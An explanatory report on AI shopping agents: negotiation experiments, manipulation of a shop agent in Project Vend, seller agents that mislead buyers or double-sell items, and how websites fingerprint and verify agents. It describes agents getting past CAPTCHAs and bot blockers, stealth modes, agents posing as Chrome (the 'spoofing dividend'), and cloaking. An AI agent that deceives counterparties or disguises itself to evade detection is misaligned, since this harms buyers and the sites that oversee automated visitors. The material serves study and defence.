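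Honest differences in style also affected results. Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness). Warm agents reached more deals. This gave them better results overall in the tenancy and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on several issues. But when they reached a deal, they got less out of it than colder agents. Dominant agents got more out of their deals but created less value for the two sides together. Entrants chose their own styles, so warm instructions may also have differed from cold ones in other ways.

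### A shop agent that customers could talk into bad deals

People can manipulate agents without technical tricks. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small office shop for about a month, choosing the stock, setting prices and chatting with customers. Employees persuaded it to issue many discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted and give away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what they had cost.

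Much of this was honest haggling, since anyone may ask for a discount and a sensible shopkeeper refuses most of the time. When an employee pointed out that almost every customer qualified for the shop's employee discount, the agent said it would drop discount codes, but it offered them again within days. It also missed an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online.

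Some employees made claims that the agent should have checked. In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the shop's new AI manager. The agent believed it. After a further suggestion, the agent announced that a human colleague had become the shop's actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to step in.

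The employees were testing the agent for fun, so ordinary customers would probably try such things less often. Anthropic had also chosen not to add new defences against manipulation.

### Sellers that mislead without being told to

Agents also mislead buyers without being told to when doing so earns them more. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) simulated a market called TruthMarketTwin, in which GPT-4o ran both the sellers and the buyers. A seller earned $4 for honestly describing a good product, $1 for honestly describing a poor one, and $6 for describing a poor one as good, which cost the buyer $4. Buyers could leave ratings, but these appeared only after a delay.

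In a second version of the market, sellers could also attach a warranty, backed by an $8 deposit for products they advertised as good. A buyer who received a poor product instead could challenge the sale for $1 and collect the $8.

| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and optional warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescribed products sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
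| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

Misdescribed products fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, which the payoffs explain. If buyers challenge a share *p* of misdescribed products under warranty, a dishonest seller earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. Once *p* exceeds 25%, this is less than the $4 from honestly selling a good product. Buyers have good reason to challenge, because a successful challenge turns their $4 loss into a $3 gain. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which similar warranties also reduced cheating by AI sellers with human buyers.

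Warranties would probably work less well in a real shop. In the simulation, a challenge always revealed the true quality, but Maya and the shop could argue for weeks about whether her headphones are "good". Warranties also did little in a test where the sellers faced a price war. Misdescribed sales averaged 8.0 with warranties and 9.8 without.

Ratings alone were weak partly because sellers could plan around them. Lei and colleagues probed the sellers' plans and found that every seller intended to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings would no longer matter, and that 63% intended to return under a new identity.

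Newer models still mislead buyers. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents that could list goods, message strangers, arrange meetings and leave ratings. After 30 simulated days, they put each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in charge of the same 20 agents for another week. All five tried to promise the same item to several buyers under ordinary instructions, and they did so more often when they had sales targets and deadlines.

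When the agents had ordinary instructions, the platform recorded about 15% of the tested sellers' deals as completed sales even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. The agents' average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from selling items they had never had.

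A double sale may result from poor bookkeeping rather than deception, but either way a buyer is left without the item. Wang and colleagues designed their platform not to reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. A platform that reserved the item at that point could prevent many double sales without judging anyone's honesty.

Sellers can also exaggerate what their products do. In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents repeatedly rewrote the descriptions of software tools, and buyer agents chose between the tools using only those descriptions. The claims grew stronger, even though the sellers' instructions didn't mention rivals or honesty. The gap between the claims and the sellers' own evidence varied about tenfold between models.

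### What a weaker agent costs

A weaker agent can lose money even when nobody misleads it. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in negotiations over electronics, cars and homes, each as both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. In one comparison, three weaker models each negotiated against DeepSeek-R1, the strong agent.

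Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it negotiated with itself. Weaker sellers got 7% to 14% less. On Maya's $189 headphones, a weak buyer would pay $2 to $4 more, and a shop with a weak seller would lose $13 to $27. These percentages are only a rough guide, because homes dominated the comparison and the average deal was worth more than $1 million.

In Anthropic's Project Deal, AI agents traded real belongings for 69 employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but employees exchanged goods in only one. In two versions, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, as their agent instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable at the time.

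Participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same person for $38.

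Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Maya could therefore be satisfied with a bad price, and a shop can't conclude from a lack of complaints that its agent bargains well.

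Telling an agent to bargain hard did not clearly help. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices their owners had set. Aggressive buyers did not clearly pay less. With 69 participants, the test may have been too small to detect a modest effect, so it does not contradict the larger MIT contest, where dominant agents got more out of their deals.

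### How a seller can learn the buyer's limit

A seller who knows a buyer's maximum price can aim for it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, sellers sometimes asked buyers for their budgets. Buyers had instructions not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did so early. Some sellers then quoted more than the retail price, and the buyers accepted. This overpayment happened mainly to buyers with large budgets, and did not happen with the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 or o4-mini.

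A larger budget could lead a buyer to pay more, even when the buyer kept it secret. Agents with a budget at or above the retail price tended to accept the first price within their budget, while those with smaller budgets kept bargaining. Average discounts differed by almost 9 percentage points between the budget levels. Maya's $200 limit is above the shop's $189 price, so her agent might not bargain very hard.

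*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that sellers built on small models such as GPT-4.1-mini often disclosed their lowest acceptable price early, despite instructions not to.

An agent can also reveal how much its principal would pay without mentioning a number. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer's agent discuss wireless headphones with a seller's agent for up to four turns. Some buyers' agents had a secret dollar budget. Others had only a description of the customer, for example as a consultant who takes long flights and wants a reliable premium product. The researchers wrote these descriptions to suggest six different maximum prices, from $50 to $500. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

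An extra $100 in the intended amount raised the estimate by about $100 when the agents had descriptions, but by only $21 when they had secret budgets. The average error was $48 with descriptions and $92 with budgets. Removing every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations made little difference, as an extra $100 still raised the estimate by $93. Alavi and Nozari conclude that the agent's questions and choices reveal the information. For example, an agent that hesitates over a $40 difference is probably shopping for someone on a tight budget.

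This leak occurs without the seller lying or the agent disobeying. But real customers who fit the same description may be willing to pay very different amounts, so a real shop's estimates would be less accurate. Alavi and Nozari also did not test whether a seller could use the estimate to charge a higher price.

### Misleading messages that did not pay

Knowing the other side's limit may be less useful than it seems. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents haggled over cheap groceries for up to six rounds. Suppose a seller can get $1 elsewhere for a bag of rice and a buyer would have to pay $2 elsewhere. A sale at any price between these limits benefits both, and they share a gain of $1. In some trials, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew its own and a range for its opponent's. The less informed agent did better with all five models, although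 economic theory predicts that the informed one will take most of the gain.

| Model on both sides | Uninformed buyer's share of the gain | Uninformed seller's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The informed agents tried to mislead their opponents. Another model scored their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). They averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which mostly meant statements that were misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, scoring between 2.3 and 2.7 on a similar scale where 2 meant judging claims critically.

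The opening offers explain why the misleading messages did not help. In about two thirds of trials, the uninformed agent opened with an offer that its opponent could not accept without a loss, because it didn't know the opponent's limit. It conceded later but still finished ahead. The informed agent opened more modestly and gave up more, perhaps because it could see that a deal was possible.

A shop should not rely on this result, because both sides always used the same model and nobody had trained these models to bargain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit. It got better prices, but its honesty scores fell, although the training never rewarded dishonesty. In one version, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer would have done better to walk away. Ignoring the seller's messages would not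 have been enough protection, because trained sellers still got high prices when the researchers removed all messages, though in far fewer deals.

### Whether declaring makes exploitation worse

These experiments show that others can exploit AI agents, but not that agents fare worse because they declare that they are AI, since none compares the same agent with and without a declaration. In the simulated markets, every trader was an AI agent. The employees in Project Vend and Project Deal knew that agents were doing the trading. Godazgar and colleagues varied the AI label and found that it lowered earnings, but their players were all people who could not exchange messages, so nobody could attempt a prompt injection.

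Declaring that an agent is an AI could plausibly make things worse. A dishonest seller who knows that a visitor is software can try tricks that would fail on a person. Honest bargainers might adapt too. Qian and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may reasonably bargain harder once they realise they face a model that concedes easily.

Whether an agent declares itself may hardly matter for some attacks. A seller can plant an instruction on a page that everyone sees, since the seller loses nothing if human visitors ignore it. Posing as a human would not protect Maya's agent from that page, although it might help against a site that shows declared agents a different page.

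It is also unclear how far results from markets of agents apply to dealings with people. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, say the evidence is mixed on whether people respond to an AI negotiator's warmth and dominance as they would to a human's. They propose keeping an agent's personality fixed while varying whether it faces a person or another AI. To measure how much an agent loses by declaring that it is an AI, researchers would also need to randomise whether it does so, while keeping its model, instructions and counterparties the same.

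### Claims, records and hard limits

An agent should treat another agent's messages as claims and never as commands. The shop's agent may claim that only two pairs are left, and Maya's agent can consider this or check it. But the shop's agent has no authority to change Maya's limit, however official its message looks. The same applies when a customer's agent tells the shop that a manager has already approved a discount.

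In the Microsoft market, some models distinguished claims from commands better than others did, so there is some evidence for choosing a resistant model as a defence. There is less evidence for just adding warnings to an agent's instructions. The buyers in Zhu and colleagues' study revealed their budgets despite instructions to protect them. The best all-round agent in the MIT contest had written safeguards, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not test it without them.

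Agents should get important facts from outside the conversation. An agent can look up a restaurant's award on the awarding body's website and take payment details from the shop's checkout instead of a chat message. This matters even when nobody is dishonest. In Project Vend, the agent for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

Anthropic found that procedures and records helped its shop. In the second phase, the agent could always see what its stock had cost, had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and could collect payment before ordering. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. But Anthropic also switched to newer models and improved the agent's other tools, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

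Adding a second AI as a manager was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after it was added. But the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic points out that the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. A check against a cost record avoids this problem because persuasion doesn't change the recorded cost.

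Spending limits should also be enforced outside the model. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the budget was only a line in the buyer's instructions. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to deals above its budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-4.1 in about 2%, always when the budget was below the retail price. If Maya's bank refuses any payment above $200, her agent can't overspend, even if it agrees to a higher price. None of these experiments tested such a limit. Project Vend came closest, since its agent had to ask a human before buying anything.

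A hard limit does not guarantee a good price. If the shop's agent talks Maya's agent into paying $199 for the $189 headphones, a bank limit of $200 will not stop the payment. Maya could keep that limit but tell her agent to spend at most $180. Her agent could not then reveal the higher figure, and it would have a reason to bargain. But it might fail to buy headphones that she would gladly have bought for $189, so it should ask her before giving up.

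## How websites detect bots and check an agent's identity

When Maya's agent opens the headphone shop's website, it may not identify itself as software. The shop still receives several clues that it is, some before the shop sends anything back. If the agent does state whose software it is, the shop may be able to check this.

### From the network address to the mouse

The first clue is the network address. The shop can look up whether it belongs to a data centre or a home internet provider, and whether earlier visitors from it caused trouble. An agent on Maya's laptop uses her home network address, so it looks like any other customer. An agent on its operator's servers is easier to spot, but the operator can route its traffic through home connections. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) recorded visits by the cloud versions of two agents,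 Browser Use and Skyvern, from 35 and 34 networks respectively. A reputation service identified at most 2% of their addresses as belonging to data centres.

Next, the visitor's software and the shop set up an encrypted connection. In its opening message, the software lists the encryption methods it supports, and this list varies between programs. The shop can condense the message into a short code, called a connection fingerprint, and compare it with the fingerprints of known programs. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had a fingerprint that no other tool shared. But agents that controlled an ordinary Chrome browser on a laptop had the same fingerprints as people using Chrome.

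The request for the page then arrives with the User-Agent string and other descriptive lines. Visitors can write whatever they like in these lines, so the name of an ordinary browser proves little. Contradictions among the lines are more revealing. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Agent Are You?* that most requests from the agent framework AutoGen contained such a contradiction. The User-Agent string usually named Microsoft's Edge browser, while another line named a version of Chrome that runs without a screen.

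The shop can also send a small program, or script, for the visitor's browser to run. The simplest bots download the page without running the script, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini assistants typically do the same. An agent with a full browser runs it, and the script can report the screen size, the fonts and the number of processor cores. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent reported 13 cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, an odd combination for a customer's computer, and Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found the same in *FP-Agent*.

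Behaviour takes the longest to observe. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria compared how seven agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum. People typed far more slowly and less evenly than any agent. Several agents pasted whole texts, Claude for Chrome normally filled in fields without pressing any keys, and Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted it and typed a similar one. All the agents scrolled in jumps. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

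### Scores, challenges and puzzles

A website can combine these clues into a risk score. On an invented scale from 0 to 100, a shop might admit visitors who score below 30, challenge those between 30 and 70, limit how many pages a minute those between 70 and 90 can load, and block everyone above that. The challenge may be a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, or "proof of work", a calculation that takes very little computing for a single visitor but a lot for a bot that makes millions of visits.

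Many of these defences no longer keep AI agents out. Fayolle and colleagues protected test websites in different ways and sent six agents to complete a simple task on each, using 16 setups with different models and settings. For comparison, they also sent three older tools that control a browser with a fixed script.

| Defence | AI agent setups that got through (of 16) | Scripted browsers that got through (of 3) |
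|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, a file that asks bots to stay away | 16 | 3 |
| A list of banned User-Agent strings | 16 | 3 |
| Anubis, a proof-of-work calculation | 16 | 3 |
| Turnstile, Cloudflare's check of the browser | 14 | 0 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blockers | 13 | 3 |
| reCAPTCHA v3, Google's background scoring | 10 | 3 |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA with a button to click | 4 | 0 |

Turnstile and Prosopo stopped all the scripted browsers because a fixed script can't handle an unexpected challenge, but an AI agent can read the challenge and work out where to click. Before AI agents existed, image-recognition software could already solve many puzzles, and bot operators could pay people to solve the rest. Proof of work doesn't test whether the visitor is human, and an agent with a full browser completes the calculation just as Maya's laptop would.

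Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, passed every defence, including combinations, when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding more puzzles might stop some agents, but it would also annoy human customers. The results may make Cloudflare's free blockers look weaker than they are, because the visits came from university addresses with a good reputation. The blockers even let through basic download tools that openly identified themselves.

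Some agents have a "stealth" mode that is supposed to hide signs of automation, but it often backfired. Google's scoring let Crawl4AI and Browser Use through in their normal modes but blocked both in stealth mode. Crawl4AI's stealth mode changed only some browser settings and set one to a value that no real browser uses. Browser Use's stealth mode sent its traffic from data-centre addresses with a bad reputation.

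### How accurate fingerprinting is

An agent that gets past a defence can still be recognisable. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of 1,370 visits, then used it to identify the tool or human behind each remaining visit.

| Information available to the classifier | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Connection and address | 80.6% |
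| Browser details | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

Agents running in the cloud were easier to identify than agents on a laptop, which share an IP address and much of their connection fingerprint with the laptop's owner. Browser details were less reliable in Wang and colleagues' study, because Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and OpenAI's Atlas browser could look identical on the same Mac. Adding data on the agents' behaviour made identification almost perfect.

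Kang and colleagues also used behaviour to correctly identify every visit by their six agents and 30 people, but only after observing the whole visit. On a scale where 1 means no errors, their classifier scored just over 0.6 after a visitor's first three requests. A shop would often have to show an agent several pages before identifying it.

These results may not carry over well to a real shop. In Fayolle and colleagues' study, the human visits came from the same two Linux laptops as the local agents, so the data lacked the variety of real customers' devices. Kang and colleagues' participants all used the researchers' laptop. Neither team tested its classifier on agents or versions absent from its training data, and several tools changed noticeably during the four months of Fayolle and colleagues' study. Agents can also change their behaviour on request. When Wang and colleagues told the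 agents to type instead of pasting, Claude for Chrome switched to keystrokes.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang and colleagues' classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare detected one. This comparison also calls for caution, because the classifier had trained on the same agents and website, while Cloudflare has to avoid blocking real customers on millions of websites.

Avoiding false alarms is difficult when agents are rare. Suppose 2% of a shop's visitors are agents, and a detector catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of people. Out of 10,000 visitors, it flags 198 agents and 98 people, so about a third of the flagged visitors are human. The shop could reasonably ask flagged visitors for an extra confirmation, but blocking them all would turn away real customers.

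### Recognised without declaring

A shop may therefore recognise Maya's agent even if the agent never declares itself. The shop may also find out which model the agent runs on. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports that a web page can tell models apart by what the agents do on the page, at least when the agents use the same browser software.

A dishonest shop can use bot detection to deceive agents. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, built a website that recognised AI agents and showed them a different page from the one people saw. The page misled a coding agent with each of the three models he tried. The agent could not have protected itself by not saying it was an AI, and its user would have seen nothing wrong when opening the same site. Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their fingerprints to look like people. That could protect them from such sites, but it would make them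 look more suspicious to an honest shop that notices the disguise.

Better detection also gives agents more reason to declare that they are AI. If websites caught half of all disguised agents instead of 5%, the penalty needed to make declaring worthwhile on a $10 task would fall from $38 to $3.80.

However, even a perfect fingerprint would not distinguish Maya from a reseller who uses the same agent.

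### Checking the address behind a name

Websites have long faced a similar problem with search engines. A shop wants Google's crawler to list its products, but any bot can call itself Google's crawler in its User-Agent string. The shop can check the visitor's network address against a list that Google publishes. It can also look up the computer name registered for the address, check that the name belongs to Google, and confirm that the name leads back to the same address. These checks work because an impostor can't easily send requests from Google's addresses.

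Google has extended this method to an AI agent, Google-Agent. According to TollBit (2026), a company that helps websites charge AI bots for access, the agent uses a distinctive User-Agent string, Google publishes its IP address ranges, and websites can check the names of the computers it uses.

Address lists work less well for smaller operators. Meunier and Major explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) that many operators rent computers from cloud companies, so an address may not show which customer was using it. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation from a previous owner. The method also fails for an agent on Maya's laptop, because its operator can't list every customer's home IP address.

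### Signing each request

A digital signature avoids these problems because it travels with the request, whatever address the request comes from. The main proposal for AI agents is Web Bot Auth, which Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, describe in their draft. It builds on an existing standard for signing web requests and works in four steps:

1. **Publishing a key.** The operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a web address.
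2. **Signing.** The agent uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers at least the name of the website it is visiting, the web address of the public key, and the times when the signature was created and will expire.
3. **Checking.** The website fetches the public key and tests whether it matches the signature. It can save the key, so later requests need no new download.
4. **Expiry.** The website rejects the signature after its expiry time. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours at most, while Cloudflare recommends about one minute, according to the online explainer *web-bot-auth*.

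Expiry matters because someone who obtains a signature could reuse it. A minimal signature covers the shop's name but not the page or the contents of an order, so a copy would work for other requests to the same shop until it expires. Encryption makes interception difficult, but companies that relay traffic for the shop can see the signature. An agent can reduce the risk by also signing the exact page, the type of request and a digest of the order. The shop can ask the agent to include a number that works only once.

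Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, wrote that he and a colleague worried that the mechanism might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would not work on another connection. The September 2026 draft does not require this.

If someone steals an operator's private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its website, but it has no way to alert every shop that has saved a copy. Each shop may keep accepting the thief's signatures until it next downloads the list of keys.

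Web Bot Auth is still a draft. In May 2025, Meunier (2025) announced the first two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. An IETF working group was due to submit specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, according to *web-bot-auth*, but the September version is still a work in progress. Companies are already using the method. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, Cloudflare checks signatures for websites it protects, and Google is experimenting with signatures for its own agent.

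### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that the signer held a key published at a particular web address. If the address is on OpenAI's website, the shop can reasonably conclude that the request came from OpenAI's software, unless someone stole the key or copied the signature. If the shop doesn't know who runs the address, it learns only that it is dealing with the same party as last time. A reseller can set up a new website, publish a key there and send requests with valid signatures. If the shop blocks that website, the reseller can set up another.

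The signature also does not show that Maya agreed to the purchase or that her agent is free of injected instructions. Meunier and Major deliberately leave authorisation out of their proposal, so a shop or bank needs separate proof of permission to pay, such as a signed mandate.

A missing signature proves even less, since neither people nor most bots sign their requests. If the website that holds the public key is temporarily down, the shop can't check the signature, but the agent may still be genuine. Meunier and Major suggest treating such a request as unverified and relying on the shop's usual bot detection. A signature that fails the check is more suspicious.

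### How many agents identify themselves

Few AI agents gave websites a reliable way to identify them at the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined public information about 30 prominent agents and asked their developers for corrections:

- For 21 agents, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI.
- Seven published a stable User-Agent string and address ranges that websites could check.
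- Six used browser-like User-Agent strings and home or local addresses that made them resemble human visitors.
- Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

These figures are based on documentation, and Staufer and colleagues did not test what the agents sent. Some agents may identify themselves even if their developers don't say so publicly, and only four developers provided substantive comments. The index also includes 13 business platforms, which generally leave disclosure to the firms that use them. The numbers may have changed since, as Google's newer agent shows.

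Some developers don't think an agent should have to follow the rules for bots. Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent, argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works like a human assistant. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Both sides have a point, since Comet may be visiting for a genuine customer but also poses risks that a human assistant does not.

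Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that website operators can no longer tell human visitors, legitimate agents and content-scraping bots apart. He is right about legitimacy, which fingerprinting doesn't show, but the fingerprinting studies suggest that a website can tell people from software, at least for agents it has studied.

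Agents also have a reason to stay silent, because some websites refuse those that declare themselves.

### Privacy and the power of gatekeepers

Signatures could make people easier to track. If OpenAI uses one key to sign requests from millions of customers' agents, a shop learns almost nothing about Maya from the signature. But if she runs her own agent at home with her own key, every shop she visits sees the same identifier, and the shops could combine their records about her. Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to one person and recommend keys that represent a company or a role. They also suggest replacing keys regularly.

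Replacing the key would not help Maya much, though. Web Bot Auth identifies an agent by the web address where its key is published, so that shops still recognise the agent after a key change. To avoid tracking, she would have to change the web address as well, and her agent would lose any good reputation it had earned. Signing through a large operator gives her more privacy from shops, but the operator can see where her agent goes.

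The alternative, fingerprinting, also reduces privacy because it collects details of people's devices, typing and mouse movements, including those of customers who have never used an agent. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a browsing session. Signatures could spare honest agents some of this scrutiny, but shops would probably continue to fingerprint human visitors, who don't have signatures.

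Identity checks could also give a few companies control over which agents can use the web. Cloudflare serves 22.7% of websites, according to figures that Fayolle and colleagues cite. It helped write the Web Bot Auth draft, and it also checks signatures, blocks bots and lets websites charge bots for access. If Cloudflare distrusted a new operator's agent, the agent could lose access to many shops at once without any of them deciding to exclude it.

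The draft does not give Cloudflare this power. Any operator can publish a key without asking permission, and any website can check signatures without using Cloudflare. This may help small operators, who would no longer need to buy their own network addresses. Meunier and Major also say that their proposal gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

A website may still refuse an agent that identifies itself. Most shops lack the time to research hundreds of operators, so many will probably rely on someone else's list of approved agents. Whoever maintains a widely used list can favour its own agents or those of its business partners. Published criteria, a right of appeal and a choice between several lists would reduce this risk. A shop could also let unknown agents browse at a limited rate and ask for more proof at the checkout, which would give new operators a chance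 to earn a reputation.

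## What websites do to agents that declare themselves

When Maya's agent tells a shop that it is ChatGPT, the shop can show it the normal page, turn it away, or show it something Maya would never see in her own browser. Web engineers call the last of these cloaking. Dishonest sites have long used it to fool search engines, but a person who clicked on the search result would still see the real page, whereas Maya may read only her agent's summary.

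### Two visits that differ in one line

To measure how often this happens, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* compares visits to the same pages made with an ordinary Chrome User-Agent string and with one that declares an AI agent. The software, network address and connection fingerprint stay the same, so a site can tell the visits apart only by the User-Agent string.

Pages also change by themselves, because advertisements rotate and headlines move. If the researchers had counted every difference in the text, 7.2% of sites would have seemed to treat one Chrome visitor differently from another, almost as many as for the AI names. They visited each page as Chrome three times, at the start, at the end and at a random point in between. They used the first and last visits to measure how much the page changed on its own, and the middle one to check whether the method would flag a normal Chrome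 visitor. It wrongly did so on 0.9% of sites. The method also found 97% of the changes for AI visitors that the researchers had planted on test pages.

Between the three Chrome visits, they opened the page under 15 other identities in random order, and the whole series took a minute or two. They counted an identity as refused only if it got an error, a block page, a challenge or no answer while all three Chrome visits succeeded.

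The researchers started with the 10,000 most popular web domains in October 2026. They removed domains that don't serve ordinary pages, domains that rejected even Chrome, and duplicates of the same site, which left 4,705 sites. On each, they opened the home page and up to two other pages, but no login pages or shopping carts. The main test used a basic program that, like ordinary AI assistants, doesn't run the pages' scripts.

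### One site in five refuses

| Name the visitor gave | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered a page |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, fetching a page for a user | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Perplexity, fetching a page for a user | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude, fetching a page for a user | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Claude's crawler for training data | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| Google's search crawler | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| A common download tool | 23.1% | 2.6% |
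| An unknown bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Chrome, at the random point | 0.2% | 0.9% |

When the researchers returned to the flagged pages four to five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred, so they were not temporary faults. Refusal rates depended on the connection. In a smaller sample of sites, 16.0% of home pages refused requests using ChatGPT's name from a home internet line, compared with 11.9% from an Australian data centre.

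Shops and travel sites were stricter than most. On average, 29% of shops and 37% of travel sites refused the names that AI assistants use when they fetch pages for people, compared with 12% of software sites. The travel figure comes from only 83 sites. Less popular shops, on domains ranked between 10,000 and one million, refused these names 13% of the time, so a small headphone shop may be less likely to refuse them than a large one.

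A shopkeeper may not know that their website turns agents away. Cloudflare and Akamai, two companies that relay and protect traffic for other firms, serve 49% of the sites in the study but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Sites behind Akamai refused the unknown bot 32% of the time and a bot using ChatGPT's name 45% of the time, so they seem to block bots in general. Sites behind Cloudflare refused the unknown bot only 0.9% of the time but the one using ChatGPT's name 27% of the time. The study can't show how many site owners chose the settings that block agents and how many just left them on.

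An agent usually can't find out in advance that a site will refuse it. Sites can publish their rules for bots in robots.txt, but when a site refused an assistant by name, its robots.txt allowed that assistant 88% of the time. And 62% of the sites whose robots.txt disallowed these assistants served them anyway. About 4% of refusals of AI names were requests for payment, so some sites were willing to admit an agent for a fee.

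Refusals also affect what agents tell their users. When the researchers gave six AI models a block page, the models' answers nearly always differed in some important way from their answers based on the real page. If Maya's agent leaves a shop out of its comparison without mentioning the block, she might think the shop doesn't sell headphones.

### The spoofing dividend

When a website refuses an agent, the agent can try again and claim to be a browser. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* defines the "spoofing dividend" as the share of an agent's refusals that disappear when the same program claims to be Chrome.

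On the university network, the basic program's dividend was 61%. Out of every 100 sites that refused the program under an AI name but admitted a person's browser, 61 let it in when it called itself Chrome. The other 39 refused it under both names, probably because they could tell it was not a full browser. On a home internet line, the dividend was 69%.

An agent that controls a real browser has even more to gain from disguise. The researchers ran a full copy of Chrome on 1,028 sites, changing only the name it gave them to ChatGPT's, and 19.3% of the sites refused it. All of these sites had admitted the same browser under its own name. A refusal rate this high makes disguise attractive unless websites catch and penalise it often enough.

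However, the researchers were only imitating ChatGPT, and a careful site has good reason to refuse a visitor that claims to be ChatGPT but connects from a university address. To see how sites treat a genuine agent, they asked Anthropic's own page fetcher to open 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. The genuine fetcher uses the same name but sends its requests from addresses that Anthropic publishes, so a site can check them.

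The fetcher received 77% of the pages. The sites blocked it on only 2%, and it declined to open another 14%, for example because of robots.txt. Most of these sites therefore seem to have refused a claim they couldn't verify, rather than Anthropic's agent itself.

Websites' treatment of false search crawlers supports this explanation. Websites generally want Google to list them, yet 21.6% refused a visitor that falsely gave the name of Google's crawler, slightly more than refused one that gave ChatGPT's name. But suspicion of impostors can't explain every refusal. News sites refused crawlers that collect AI training data more often than the false Google crawler (28% compared with 18%), which suggests that some publishers object to AI training in particular.

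The genuine fetcher's result suggests that verified identity may help agents get access, but it covers only one company's fetcher and 180 pages. The fetcher also ran on different software from the imitation, so its address may not be the only reason sites let it in. The study did not test signed requests. A site that lets an agent read its home page might still block it at checkout.

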